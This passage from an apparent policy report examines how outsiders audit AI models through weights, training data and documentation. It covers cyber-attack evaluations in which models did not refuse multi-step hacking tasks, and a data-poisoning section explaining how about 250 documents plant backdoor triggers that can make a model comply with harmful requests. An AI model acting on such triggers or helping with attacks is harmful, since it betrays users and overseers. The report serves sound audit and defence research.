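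The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone gave it a way in. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

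None of these tests requires the weights, and the weights weren't public when the results came out. But the testers' estimate of K3's overall cyber ability comes from ExploitBench alone, which makes it less certain than their estimates for other models. The British institute had already said it would test K3 on the same basis as other open models once the weights were public.

CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 two weeks earlier shows that outsiders who have the weights can test a model without going through its developer. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the centre downloaded the weights, ran them on its own cloud servers and never used Z.ai's API. It first repeated two of Z.ai's published benchmark results, which confirmed that it had set the model up properly. It then ran nine capability tests, including a private one on moving software from one programming language to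 another, on which GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 80.1%. Because the model ran on government machines, Z.ai could not see the private questions or adjust the model during the test, a safeguard that an American agency has good reason to want when it examines a Chinese company's product.

CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests for help with hacking, but never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building an attack step by step. CAISI didn't remove the model's refusals and measure what it would do without them, which is the one test that requires the weights, so it warns that its misuse figures are a lower bound. For the capability tests, the American models ran with their outer safeguards switched off, which the public versions don't allow. Closed models can therefore be tested more deeply than the public can test them, if the developer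 agrees.

A fixed model also lets different testers check each other's results. CAISI's July report scores GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, while the joint report on K3 scores GLM-5.2 at 24%. The gap is small, but it is nearly a third of K3's lead. Anyone with enough hardware can download GLM-5.2, run the public ExploitBench, and find out how much the score depends on the set-up.

### Whether access has to be public

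Casper and colleagues describe several ways a developer could let auditors work with a model's weights without releasing them to anyone else. A research API can let auditors run their own programs on the model without copying it. For tests that an API can't support, auditors can work in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites. Contracts and professional rules can set penalties for leaks, as they already do for financial auditors who see a company's secrets.

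Charnock and colleagues sort such arrangements into three levels. They suggest the lowest, which combines queries with minimal information about the model, for minor updates. They suggest the highest for models whose abilities have increased sharply or whose release depends on the outcome. It combines full access to activations, gradients and fine-tuning with comprehensive information, including detailed breakdowns of the training data and full reports of the developer's own tests. An auditor at that level would know much more than someone who downloads Kimi K3.

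Another advantage of vetted access is that an auditor who works with the developer can finish before release, when the findings can still influence the decision. Z.ai went some way toward this in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. A select group of launch partners would get access first, according to the journalists Baptista and Chen. A Beijing-based researcher told them that, to the researcher's knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed open weights for safety reasons before.

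People can still test a hosted model without an invitation, but probing it for dangerous answers may break the developer's terms of use, and they could lose their accounts or face a lawsuit. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating these testers as the software industry treats people who report security holes. Developers would promise not to punish testers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules. They would also run programmes for receiving reports of many kinds of flaws, which testers would submit on a standard form. Shared infrastructure would pass each report on to other developers whose models might have the same flaw. The proposal would protect far more testers than any list of approved auditors, though most would still have only black-box access.

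The objection to vetted access is that the developer chooses its examiners. Z.ai, for example, picked the launch partners for GLM-5.3. A company can invite friendly auditors, set a short deadline, and drop an auditor whose last report was embarrassing. It can also limit what the auditor can verify. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI told METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR had to take that on trust. Casper and colleagues expect developers to limit access unless the law requires more.

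A law could answer much of this objection by letting a regulator appoint the auditors and set the terms. But official auditors have interests too. When CAISI evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, the US Secretary of Commerce said the report made clear "that American AI dominates", according to NIST. The scores could still be right, but a reader might want a second opinion. Anyone can get one on DeepSeek's models because the weights are public, but for a closed model the public has to rely on whoever was given access.

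Outsiders also ask questions that no official test covers, since no panel of approved auditors will think of everything worth checking. A government may care most about cyberattacks and weapons, while a hospital wants to know how the model handles drug doses in Portuguese. A model's answers can change with the language. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, reports that the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when testers asked in Chinese, but with only 7% in English.

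Vetted access is better for deciding whether to release a model, because it comes before that decision and can allow deeper testing. Outsiders with public weights are better placed to check the approved examiners' work and find what they missed. A developer can provide both, as Z.ai could have done by inviting independent auditors during its two-week delay.

### What the weights leave out

Even with complete access to the weights, outsiders often can't tell where a behaviour came from. An auditor may find that a model favours one country's interests and even locate the activations involved. But the auditor would need information about the training data and methods to tell whether the developer intended this or the model absorbed it from web pages.

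The weights also differ from the product most people use, because the host adds its own safeguards and can change them at any time. Z.ai described systems for GLM-5.3 that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. An auditor who downloads the weights tests the model without these systems and may conclude that the hosted service is less safe than it is. The auditor may also underestimate the service's risks if, for example, the host adds a search tool that gives the model abilities it lacks on its own.

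CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's API could give different results from its own, especially on security and safeguards. It had to choose which version of GLM-5.2 to run, and picked a compressed one because Z.ai seemed to be serving that version to its users. Finding out what a hosted service does requires querying the service. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, partly because the results show how the system actually behaves. An auditor of Kimi K3 would need to test both the downloaded file and Moonshot's own service, and Moonshot can still close the account used to test its service.

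## What training data and code reveal that weights do not

Some safety questions concern how a developer made a model. An auditor may want to know whether the training set contained illegal images or the questions used in a test, which documents influenced a particular answer, or whether somebody planted documents to change the model's behaviour. An auditor who has the training data can search it for the answers, but one who has only the weights has to infer them from what the model does. That works fairly well for some of these questions and hardly at all for others.

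### Illegal material in the training set

LAION-5B is a list of 5.8 billion links to images on the public web, with a caption for each. The non-profit LAION published it for research, and developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. In 2023 a researcher saw keywords in the captions that suggested child sexual abuse material and alerted David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, according to Fortune (2023).

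Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched mainly with PhotoDNA, Microsoft software that reduces an image to a fingerprint and compares it with those of known abuse images. Thiel also used classifiers and looked for images that closely resembled others. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers never viewed the abuse images. They reported the matches to child-protection organisations, which confirmed them where possible. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* counts 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside groups validated 1,008. The validated instances amount to about one link in six million.

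LAION withdrew the dataset at once. Eight months later it published a cleaned version and acknowledged that its own filters had missed the links (LAION, 2024). To clean the dataset, it checked for matches with more than 16 million fingerprints from British and Canadian child-protection groups and removed 2,236 links, many of them probably dead. LAION also complained that it had learned of the audit from journalists the day before publication, not from Stanford.

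Stable Diffusion's weights would not have shown whether it was trained on images of real child abuse, because a model that produces sexual images of children may have combined what it learned from legal pornography and from ordinary photographs of children.

When training data is private, only the developer can search it for child sexual abuse material. Amazon did so in 2025 and reported hundreds of thousands of suspected items to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, according to *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star. Amazon removed the items before training but gave almost no information about where they came from, and an official at the centre said investigators could do nothing with the reports.

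Pfefferkorn writes in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that all 380,000 AI-related reports of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that Amazon filed in the first half of 2025 came from scans of training data. The reports were labelled only "Generative AI", and for six months journalists and lawmakers took them as evidence of large numbers of AI-made abuse images. Amazon said its scan was deliberately over-inclusive and produced a high percentage of false positives. Amazon may have protected its models better than LAION's filters protected LAION-5B, but outsiders can't tell how many of Amazon's matches were real.

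An auditor can also examine training data before a model's release. In 2022, Google decided not to release Imagen, an image generator it had trained on a LAION dataset, after an audit of the data found pornography and racist slurs (Fortune, 2023).

Training data matters less for dangerous text, such as instructions for growing a pathogen, because the harm comes from what the model can tell people, and testers can measure that with the weights. The data would still show whether the developer had filtered such text out and what the filter missed.

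### Test questions in the training set

A model trained on a test's questions and answers can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. An auditor who has the training data can search it for the test's questions and discount the scores on any it contains. Ai2 released its tool for this search along with Olmo 3's data, so outsiders can repeat the search or check other tests.

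In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for leaked test problems without access to the training data. They gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used mathematics test, and asked them to continue the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8%. On a newer test, the rate was zero for both models. The obvious explanation is that Qwen was trained on MATH-500.

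The leak had already misled researchers. Several studies had reported that Qwen models improved at mathematics even when trained with random rewards. Wu and colleagues repeated the training with arithmetic problems that a program had generated after Qwen's release, and only correct rewards produced steady improvement. The random rewards had apparently helped Qwen recall memorised answers.

Anyone could try the same completion test on Llama 4 or Kimi K3, but a low score would be hard to interpret. A model may have trained on a question, or on a reworded copy, without memorising the exact text. High scores also need a comparison, because some endings are easy to guess. When Wu and colleagues supplied 80% of each problem from the newer test, Qwen and Llama each completed 5% of the problems exactly.

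### The documents behind an answer

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds passages in an Ai2 model's answer that also occur in that model's training data. For OLMo 2 32B, an earlier model in the family, the tool searched 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. It takes about four and a half seconds for an average answer.

It is this fast because Ai2 sorts the training text in advance. The index lists every position in the text in the alphabetical order of the words that follow, so the program can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. It works in several steps:

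1. It finds the longest passages in the answer that appear word for word in the data.
2. It scores each passage by multiplying together the frequencies of its tokens. Long passages with rare words get the lowest scores, and the program keeps those, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and merges any overlaps.
4. It ranks the documents by how closely they match the subject of the conversation.

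In one example, the model solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, and OLMoTrace found one of its calculation steps, word for word, in the data from the later stages of training. The model had therefore seen that step, though it may still have worked out the rest. Many matches are less informative. An AI judge gave the top-ranked document an average relevance of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3, and the top five an average of 1.50.

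Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer. Other methods estimate how much each training example influenced an output, but they need too much computing to work on trillions of tokens. OLMoTrace can also miss the real source if the wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens but was ineffective on those longer than 15, because each new name broke up the match.

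Without the training data, an auditor can search the web for the same phrases and may find a likely source. But the web changes, and search results don't show which pages the developer used. They also won't include private training documents, such as those that revealed the hidden aim in the 2025 auditing experiment.

### Poisoned data

Much training text comes from public websites that strangers can edit. An attacker who can get documents into a training set can try to give the model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Tests on ordinary prompts miss it, and it can survive safety training, as *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) notes.

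*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The team, mainly from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish to each training set.

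With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100. The number needed hardly changed with model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed, and the number of poisoned examples determined whether the attack worked. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

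A model that writes gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later stages of training. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, so their results do not show what would happen in a model the size of Kimi K3.

Poisoned documents would still be hard to find by reading the data. In a collection the size of OLMo 2's, 250 documents would be one in 13 million. An auditor could search for gibberish or a suspected trigger, but an attacker could write fluent documents around a phrase that nobody thinks to look for. Souly and colleagues also cite an attack that taught a model to give a particular response to a prompt, although neither the prompt nor the response appeared in the training text. They argue that the defender nevertheless has an advantage, because the attacker has to choose the poison first and the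 defender can then inspect the data and the model. Only OpenAI can inspect both for gpt-oss-120b.

Outsiders who have only the weights can still detect some backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a scanner that tries to extract poisoned examples a model has memorised, then works out the trigger from them. It flagged 36 of 41 models with a simple backdoor and none of 13 clean ones. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context. For detecting poisoning, the weights may be as useful to an auditor as the data, though having both would be better.

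### Rerunning the training

The most reliable way to find out how a document affected a model is to retrain the model without it. An auditor needs the training code and settings to do this, as well as the data. Intermediate checkpoints reduce the computation needed, because the auditor can start partway through training.

Souly and colleagues did this with Pythia, a family of open models from 2023. Its developers had released the code, the checkpoints and the state of the optimiser, the part of the training program that tracks how to adjust the weights. The team resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point, adding documents meant to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied how many poisoned examples each batch of text contained and how often such batches occurred. The total number of poisoned examples again mattered most. When they continued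 training on clean text, the backdoor slowly faded, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

With only a finished model, the team could have added a backdoor by fine-tuning, but not seen how poisoned data would have affected the model partway through its original training.

Checkpoints can also show when a behaviour appeared. Suppose a model reproduces a false medical claim, and the checkpoint from step 51,000 does too but the one from step 50,000 doesn't. An auditor who knows the order of the data can then concentrate on the training data used between those steps. This will work less well if the behaviour built up gradually.

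In principle, outsiders could use the same materials to check the developer's account of its own data. An auditor could resume training from one checkpoint with the published data and see whether the result comes close to the next checkpoint. A large gap would suggest that the developer had left something out, which a search of the published dataset could not reveal.

The amount of computing needed depends heavily on the size of the model. The table gives Ai2's figures for its own runs. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour, and the newer processors used for Olmicro do more in that time.

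| Training run | Processors | Time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmicro 275M, pretraining only | 8 | About a day | About 190 |
| Olmicro 2.7B | 128 | About a week | About 21,500 |
| Extra training that turned Olmo 3 Think 32B into Olmo 3.1 | 224 | 21 days | About 113,000 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, from the start | Up to 1,024 | About 56 days | About 1.4 million |

At the $2 per GPU-hour that Ai2 assumes, the last run would cost $2.75 million, and the extra training for Olmo 3.1 about $226,000. A doctoral student with access to one good server could retrain the smallest model. A well-funded laboratory could retrain the 2.7-billion-parameter model, or repeat the part of Olmo 3's training between two checkpoints. Few groups outside industry and government could repeat all of Olmo 3's training, and hardly anyone could retrain a leading model, even if its developer published everything.

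### What publication costs, and the alternatives

The searches that help auditors can help other people too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace makes copyrighted text, personal information and toxic material in the training data easier to find. An author could use it to discover an unlicensed copy of their own book, which is one reason a company might prefer to keep its data private.

A careful clean-up of a dataset can miss privacy problems. While LAION was removing abuse material, Human Rights Watch sent it 399 links to images that might reveal private information about children. Nothing in those images was illegal, so LAION could not have found them by checking against lists of known abuse images. LAION could confirm only part of the reports but removed all the matching links.

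Publishing hazardous training data can itself do harm, because a public list of links to abuse images also helps people find them, and no one can recall the list once it is out. The Stanford Internet Observatory notes how hard it is to clean an open dataset, or stop its distribution, when no central body hosts the images. LAION had a partial remedy for people who still held old copies, who could delete every link missing from the new version. This removed tens of millions of mostly harmless links without showing which ones led to abuse.

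Developers who won't publish their training data could, for example, offer a searchable index instead. Liu and colleagues say that OLMoTrace can work for any model whose provider has the full training data, so OpenAI could let the public search gpt-oss-120b's data without offering it for download. OLMoTrace shows 80 tokens around each match, but a more cautious developer could return only the number of matches.

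A developer could also let approved auditors search the data on its own computers. Auditors could check for abuse images without looking at the pictures by matching fingerprints, as Thiel and LAION both did. If an independent auditor had run Amazon's scan, the public might have learned sooner what the 380,000 reports meant. LAION controls its cleaned dataset more loosely, letting people download it after they state their affiliation and agree to use it for research.

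The easiest alternative is a written description of the data. EU law requires a short one, called a training-content summary. The table compares what each option allows.

| Question | Full data | Public search index | Approved auditors only | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it contain known illegal images? | Yes | Only if the index includes image fingerprints | Yes | No |
| Does it contain a test's questions? | Yes | Yes, if the wording is the same | Yes | Only if the developer looked |
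| Has someone poisoned it? | Sometimes | Only for a suspected trigger | Sometimes | No |
| Which documents match an answer? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can anyone repeat the check? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Outsiders who see only an index or description of the training data have to trust that the developer included everything. Approved auditors may be able to check this if they can also see the training code and the logs of the training run.

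### Whether "open source AI" must include the data

The Open Source Initiative's definition doesn't require developers to release the training data itself. Smith and colleagues, one of whom works for the Initiative, list privacy, licensing and consent among the obstacles to full release. A hospital can't publish the patient records it used to train a model, and a company that pays for a newspaper archive usually can't give the archive away. If the definition required the data, neither could call its model open source, even if it released everything else.

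Critics reply that the training data is the closest thing a model has to source code, because the weights encode patterns from it. In a thread on the Initiative's forum, *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse warned that a definition vague about datasets "risks being toothless and vulnerable to open-washing". LAION argues for public datasets on the practical ground that many people can inspect and keep improving them. Its own history supports this only in part. Outsiders found the abuse material because the dataset was public, but only after developers had trained popular models on it.

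The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) argues that users can't fully investigate why a model gives a certain output without the training code and either the training data or an account of it. Its main example is a study in which researchers added new information to Olmo's training data and watched the model memorise and forget it. But the Initiative says this study used the full dataset and the checkpoints, so a written account of the data would not have been enough.

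The critics are right about what auditors can check. A description can help an auditor decide where to look, but nobody can search it for an abuse image, a leaked question or a planted document. The Initiative's better argument is that a strict rule would shut out the hospital with its patient records along with a company that simply prefers secrecy. A searchable index would help with some of these checks without a full release, but a developer would get no credit under either rule for providing one, because the Initiative already accepts a description and the critics would not accept an index.

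## What published documentation adds and how often it is missing

A developer can use documentation to explain things that nobody could learn from the weights, data or code alone, such as what it built the model for, which weaknesses it already knows about, and which safety tests it ran before release. Without the model card for gpt-oss-120b, for example, outsiders wouldn't know that OpenAI had run its weapons test, or what result it had when it decided to release the model.

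Developers can also make mistakes or leave things out, so it matters how much of a document outsiders can check. The table assumes that outsiders have the weights but not the training data.

| What the developer documents | What outsiders can check with the weights |
|---|---|
| Size and architecture | Nearly everything, by inspecting the files |
| Benchmark scores | Most of them, if the developer published its prompts and settings |
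| Safety tests | Results from public tests, but not those that relied on private questions, hired experts or an unreleased version |
| Known limits | Whether the listed limits are real, but not whether the developer knew of others |
| Data sources | Very little |
| Computing used in training | A rough estimate, if the developer states how much text it used |
| Intended use | Nothing, because it is a statement of the developer's intentions |

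The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A common estimate of that total is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters takes 6 × 10^24 operations with 10 trillion tokens, which is under the threshold, and 1.2 × 10^25 with 20 trillion, which is over it. Anyone can count the parameters in a downloaded model, but the files look much the same in both cases, so a regulator has to rely on the developer's figure or records.

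Statements that outsiders can't check still have some value. If the documentation says a model is unsuitable for medical advice, a hospital can choose another one. If a company writes that it used no private messages in training and a leak proves otherwise, the document becomes evidence against the company.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their flagship models. The questions cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing (34 questions), the model itself, including its risks and release (30), and its use afterwards (36). Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies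 could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

The mean score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. Part of that fall comes from a harder test. The researchers wrote 55 new questions, kept only nine unchanged, and scored a somewhat different set of companies. But some companies also disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that the company released no technical report for Llama 4.

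Twelve of the 13 companies released results on what their models can do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers couldn't tell how far memorised answers had raised the scores.

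Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 50 points for the five companies with open-weight flagships and 35 for the eight with closed ones. The open-weight group was ahead in all three parts of the index. But two companies account for the lead: IBM, which scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and AI21 Labs, which scored 66. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, scored 32, 31 and 26, and their average was below that of the closed developers. The median score was also lower for open-weight companies, at 32, than for closed ones, at 37.

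Because one group has only five companies, a change of strategy at IBM alone could reverse the result. The index also leaves out non-profits and universities, including Ai2 and the Swiss group behind Apertus.

### What later releases leave out

A company's score can hide differences between its models. *What Carries Forward* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied 24 of the index's questions, all about pretraining, to 41 releases from 17 model families. Of the releases, 27 were open-weight and 14 were what the paper calls "open source/reproducible", which is close to fully open. ChatGPT made a first pass through the documents, and both researchers then checked every answer.

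The open-weight releases averaged 5.19 points out of 24, and the reproducible ones averaged 16.07. The best open-weight release scored 10, and the worst reproducible one scored 14. Much of this gap follows from the definitions, because publishing data and code makes a release count as reproducible and also earns points. The low open-weight scores still show how little else usually comes with the weights.

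Islam and Zaman then compared 24 pairs of successive releases. Scores fell in 11 pairs, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. In total, developers met 28 requirements they had missed in the previous release and failed 38 they had previously met.

Developers nearly always describe the stages of training, and most give the size of the dataset, but they are much less likely to explain what was in it. Of the 27 open-weight releases, 23 met the requirement on data size, five had an adequate explanation of how the developer acquired the data, and one had a list of its main public datasets. None had a full breakdown by subject. Only two of the 41 releases met the requirement on computing used in the final training run, though developers gave partial figures for some others.

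This happened with Llama even though its documents got longer. For the first Llama, Meta named its data sources and gave the proportion it drew from each. For Llama 3.1, it explained its data processing in more detail but gave only broad categories of content. Llama's score fell from 10 to 6 and then rose to 8, but Meta did not name its sources again. DeepSeek's first three releases each scored 6, and its next three scored 5, 4 and 3.

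Ai2 also dropped some details between OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. Both models scored 17. Ai2 gained three points by describing its web crawling, the subjects in its data and its hardware, and lost three by no longer disclosing the total computing used, the company that supplied it and the models OLMo depended on.

A developer can lose a point without having become more secretive. It may have used the same method as before without mentioning it, and Islam and Zaman gave credit for older documents only if the developer stated that they still applied. They recommend that each new release list which earlier descriptions remain valid. Such a list would take developers little work, and without it readers can't tell whether a method was left out because it hadn't changed or because the developer chose not to disclose it.

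The sample probably flatters open-weight models. To qualify, a release normally needed a technical report, which Llama 4 lacks.

### Mentions of the AI Act on Hugging Face

Most open models come from people and small groups that indexes don't score. They usually publish on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, where each project can have a card describing it. For *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) collected the cards of all public projects created on the site up to 2 September 2026. By then, the EU's rules for general-purpose models had applied for 13 months, and the European Commission had been able to fine developers for one month.

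Of 4.2 million cards, 1,394 (0.033%) mentioned the AI Act. The total includes cards for datasets and demonstration apps. Among model cards alone, 1,012 out of about two million mentioned it, or one in 2,000.

The mentions contained little evidence. Two researchers sorted them by hand and classed 94% of those on model cards as statements about compliance or responsibility, often only a sentence or two long. Some owners asserted that their model complied, while others wrote that users in the EU were responsible for following the law. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that owners mostly address who is responsible and seldom explain how they comply.

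Nine cards, including some for datasets, stated that the Act or part of it didn't apply. One owner argued that a model wasn't general-purpose because its training had used less than 10^23 operations. That figure comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, and the Act's definition has no such limit.

The tiny share may understate compliance. Many projects on the site are small or specialised and have no duties under the rules for general-purpose models, and a developer can publish everything the law requires without mentioning the law. A third of the model projects had no card, which is a better sign of poor documentation.

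Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that some publishers are counting on the Act's open-source exemption, but this is a guess because they didn't ask any publishers. Relying on the exemption would often be a mistake, because uploading a model is not enough to qualify, and publishers of models that do qualify must still provide a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

### The training-data summaries that EU law requires

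That summary is the best test of how developers behave when a disclosure is compulsory, because the duty covers open and closed models alike. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the form they must fill in as a "common minimal baseline". It has three sections:

1. The developer identifies itself and the model, and gives the types and approximate amount of training data.
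2. It lists its sources under separate headings for public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, data from users, synthetic data and anything else.
3. It explains how it respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, looks for these summaries and grades them. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain that an evaluator answers up to 242 questions about a summary, skipping those that don't apply, and gives 0, ½ or 1 for each. More important questions carry more weight, on a scale from 1 to 25 according to the lab's *Methodology*. The answers produce two scores. Transparency measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. Usefulness measures whether people such as copyright holders can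 find it, understand it and act on it. An A+ needs at least 95%, a C at least 50%, and anything below 25% is an F.

The first paper compared five documents. The best came from the Swiss AI Initiative, for its fully open Apertus models, and the worst from Microsoft, for its open-weight model Phi-4.

| | Apertus | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A PDF that closely follows the template | A sparse "data summary" with sections missing |
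| Transparency on public datasets | 100% | 3.7% |
| Transparency on scraped websites | 100% | 0% |
| Transparency on user data | 100% | 0% |
| Transparency on data processing | 100% | 52% |
| Overall transparency | 92.9% (A) | 33.3% (D) |
| Overall usefulness | 97.1% (A+) | 24.5% (F) |

The Swiss group filled in every field and marked those that didn't apply. Asked about training data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which doesn't describe the data. The comparison is a little unfair to Microsoft, because it never labelled the document as its legal summary. Phi-4 also came out before the duty to publish a summary began in August 2025, so Microsoft has until August 2027 to publish one.

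The evaluators assume that a developer's answers are true unless they contradict one another, so a well-written false summary could earn an A. Anyone can check the Swiss group's answers against its published data, but most other developers' answers can't be checked this way. A company with little to declare can also score well. Bria AI wrote that it had trained an image model only on licensed data, which the template asks relatively little about, and scored 87% for transparency.

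Most developers were late. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found no meaningful summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's new models. By March 2026 only four providers, all small or open-source, had published a summary, according to the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026). Fines became possible on 2 August, and by 7 August the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries and thought 20 were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026).

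AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* shows that the count had doubled to 80 summaries by early December 2026, and that the lab had graded 64 of them. It also lists 46 models whose summaries the lab couldn't find. Published summaries therefore made up 63% of the total, slightly below August's 66%. These shares are approximate because one summary can cover several models and the lab's list of missing summaries is preliminary.

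The site gives no overall average, but across its 64 pairs of grades, the median is C+ for transparency and C for usefulness. Only 15 summaries earned a B or better for transparency, and 11 did for usefulness.

In August the AI Accountability Lab described several common faults in developers' summaries. Most developers wrote that they had used Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, but didn't state which version, so nobody could look up the pages. No developer listed the websites it had crawled itself, although the template asks for them. Some, including Mistral, didn't give the names of their crawlers, which website owners need in order to block them. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain steps to filter illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it did. Many summaries were also hard to find; OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation.

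Models missing the compulsory document include gpt-oss, which OpenAI released just after the duty began, and recent models from IBM and Writer, the two highest scorers in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A company may fully answer researchers' questions one year and still fail to produce a compulsory document the next.

### Whether open models need less paperwork

If open models need less paperwork because their developers are already transparent, open-weight developers should already disclose more than closed ones on the topics the paperwork is meant to cover. The next table averages the scores Wan and colleagues gave on seven topics. It splits the open-weight companies into two groups because their results differ so much.

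| Topic | IBM and AI21 Labs | Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta | Eight closed developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model | 88% | 75% | 13% |
| How the developer acquired data | 96% | 22% | 18% |
| Size and contents of the data | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| Computing | 61% | 26% | 17% |
| Risks and risk tests | 80% | 13% | 28% |
| Safeguards trained into the model | 70% | 7% | 40% |
| Monitoring after release | 86% | 10% | 45% |

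Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclosed much more than the closed developers only on basic facts about their models, such as size and architecture. Outsiders could have found most of these in the files anyway. The three disclosed a little more about data and computing, where the closed developers disclosed very little, and much less about risks, safeguards and monitoring.

There are some excuses for this. The researchers compiled the reports for Alibaba and DeepSeek, and companies that write their own tend to score higher, though the researchers also compiled the reports for four of the closed developers. A company that releases its weights also can't monitor everyone who runs them, but it can still report its own safety tests.

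The graded summaries support the same conclusion. Small open developers, including Pleias and OpenLLM France, took most of the top places. Large companies scored much the same whether or not they had published the weights. Google got a C+ and a C for its open-weight Gemma 4, and the same two grades for its closed Gemini 3 Pro. DeepSeek got two D+ grades for its open-weight V4, while OpenAI got a C+ and a D+ for its closed GPT-6 Astra. In the V4 model card, DeepSeek describes part of its pretraining data only as "publicly available information on the internet".

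Wan and colleagues attribute most of the variation in their index to each company's own choices, and these pairs fit that explanation. Whether a developer publishes weights is therefore a poor guide to whether it will publish anything about its data or safety tests.

The argument for lighter paperwork is stronger for fully open models, because outsiders can work out some of the missing information themselves. None of the 14 reproducible releases in Islam and Zaman's sample came with an adequate breakdown of languages, for instance, but where the full dataset is public, anyone with enough computing power can work out the breakdown. Outsiders can recover only facts about how the developer built the model this way. Even a complete dataset doesn't show whether the developer tested before release if the model would help with weapons, or what the results were.

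## How much misuse risk a public release adds

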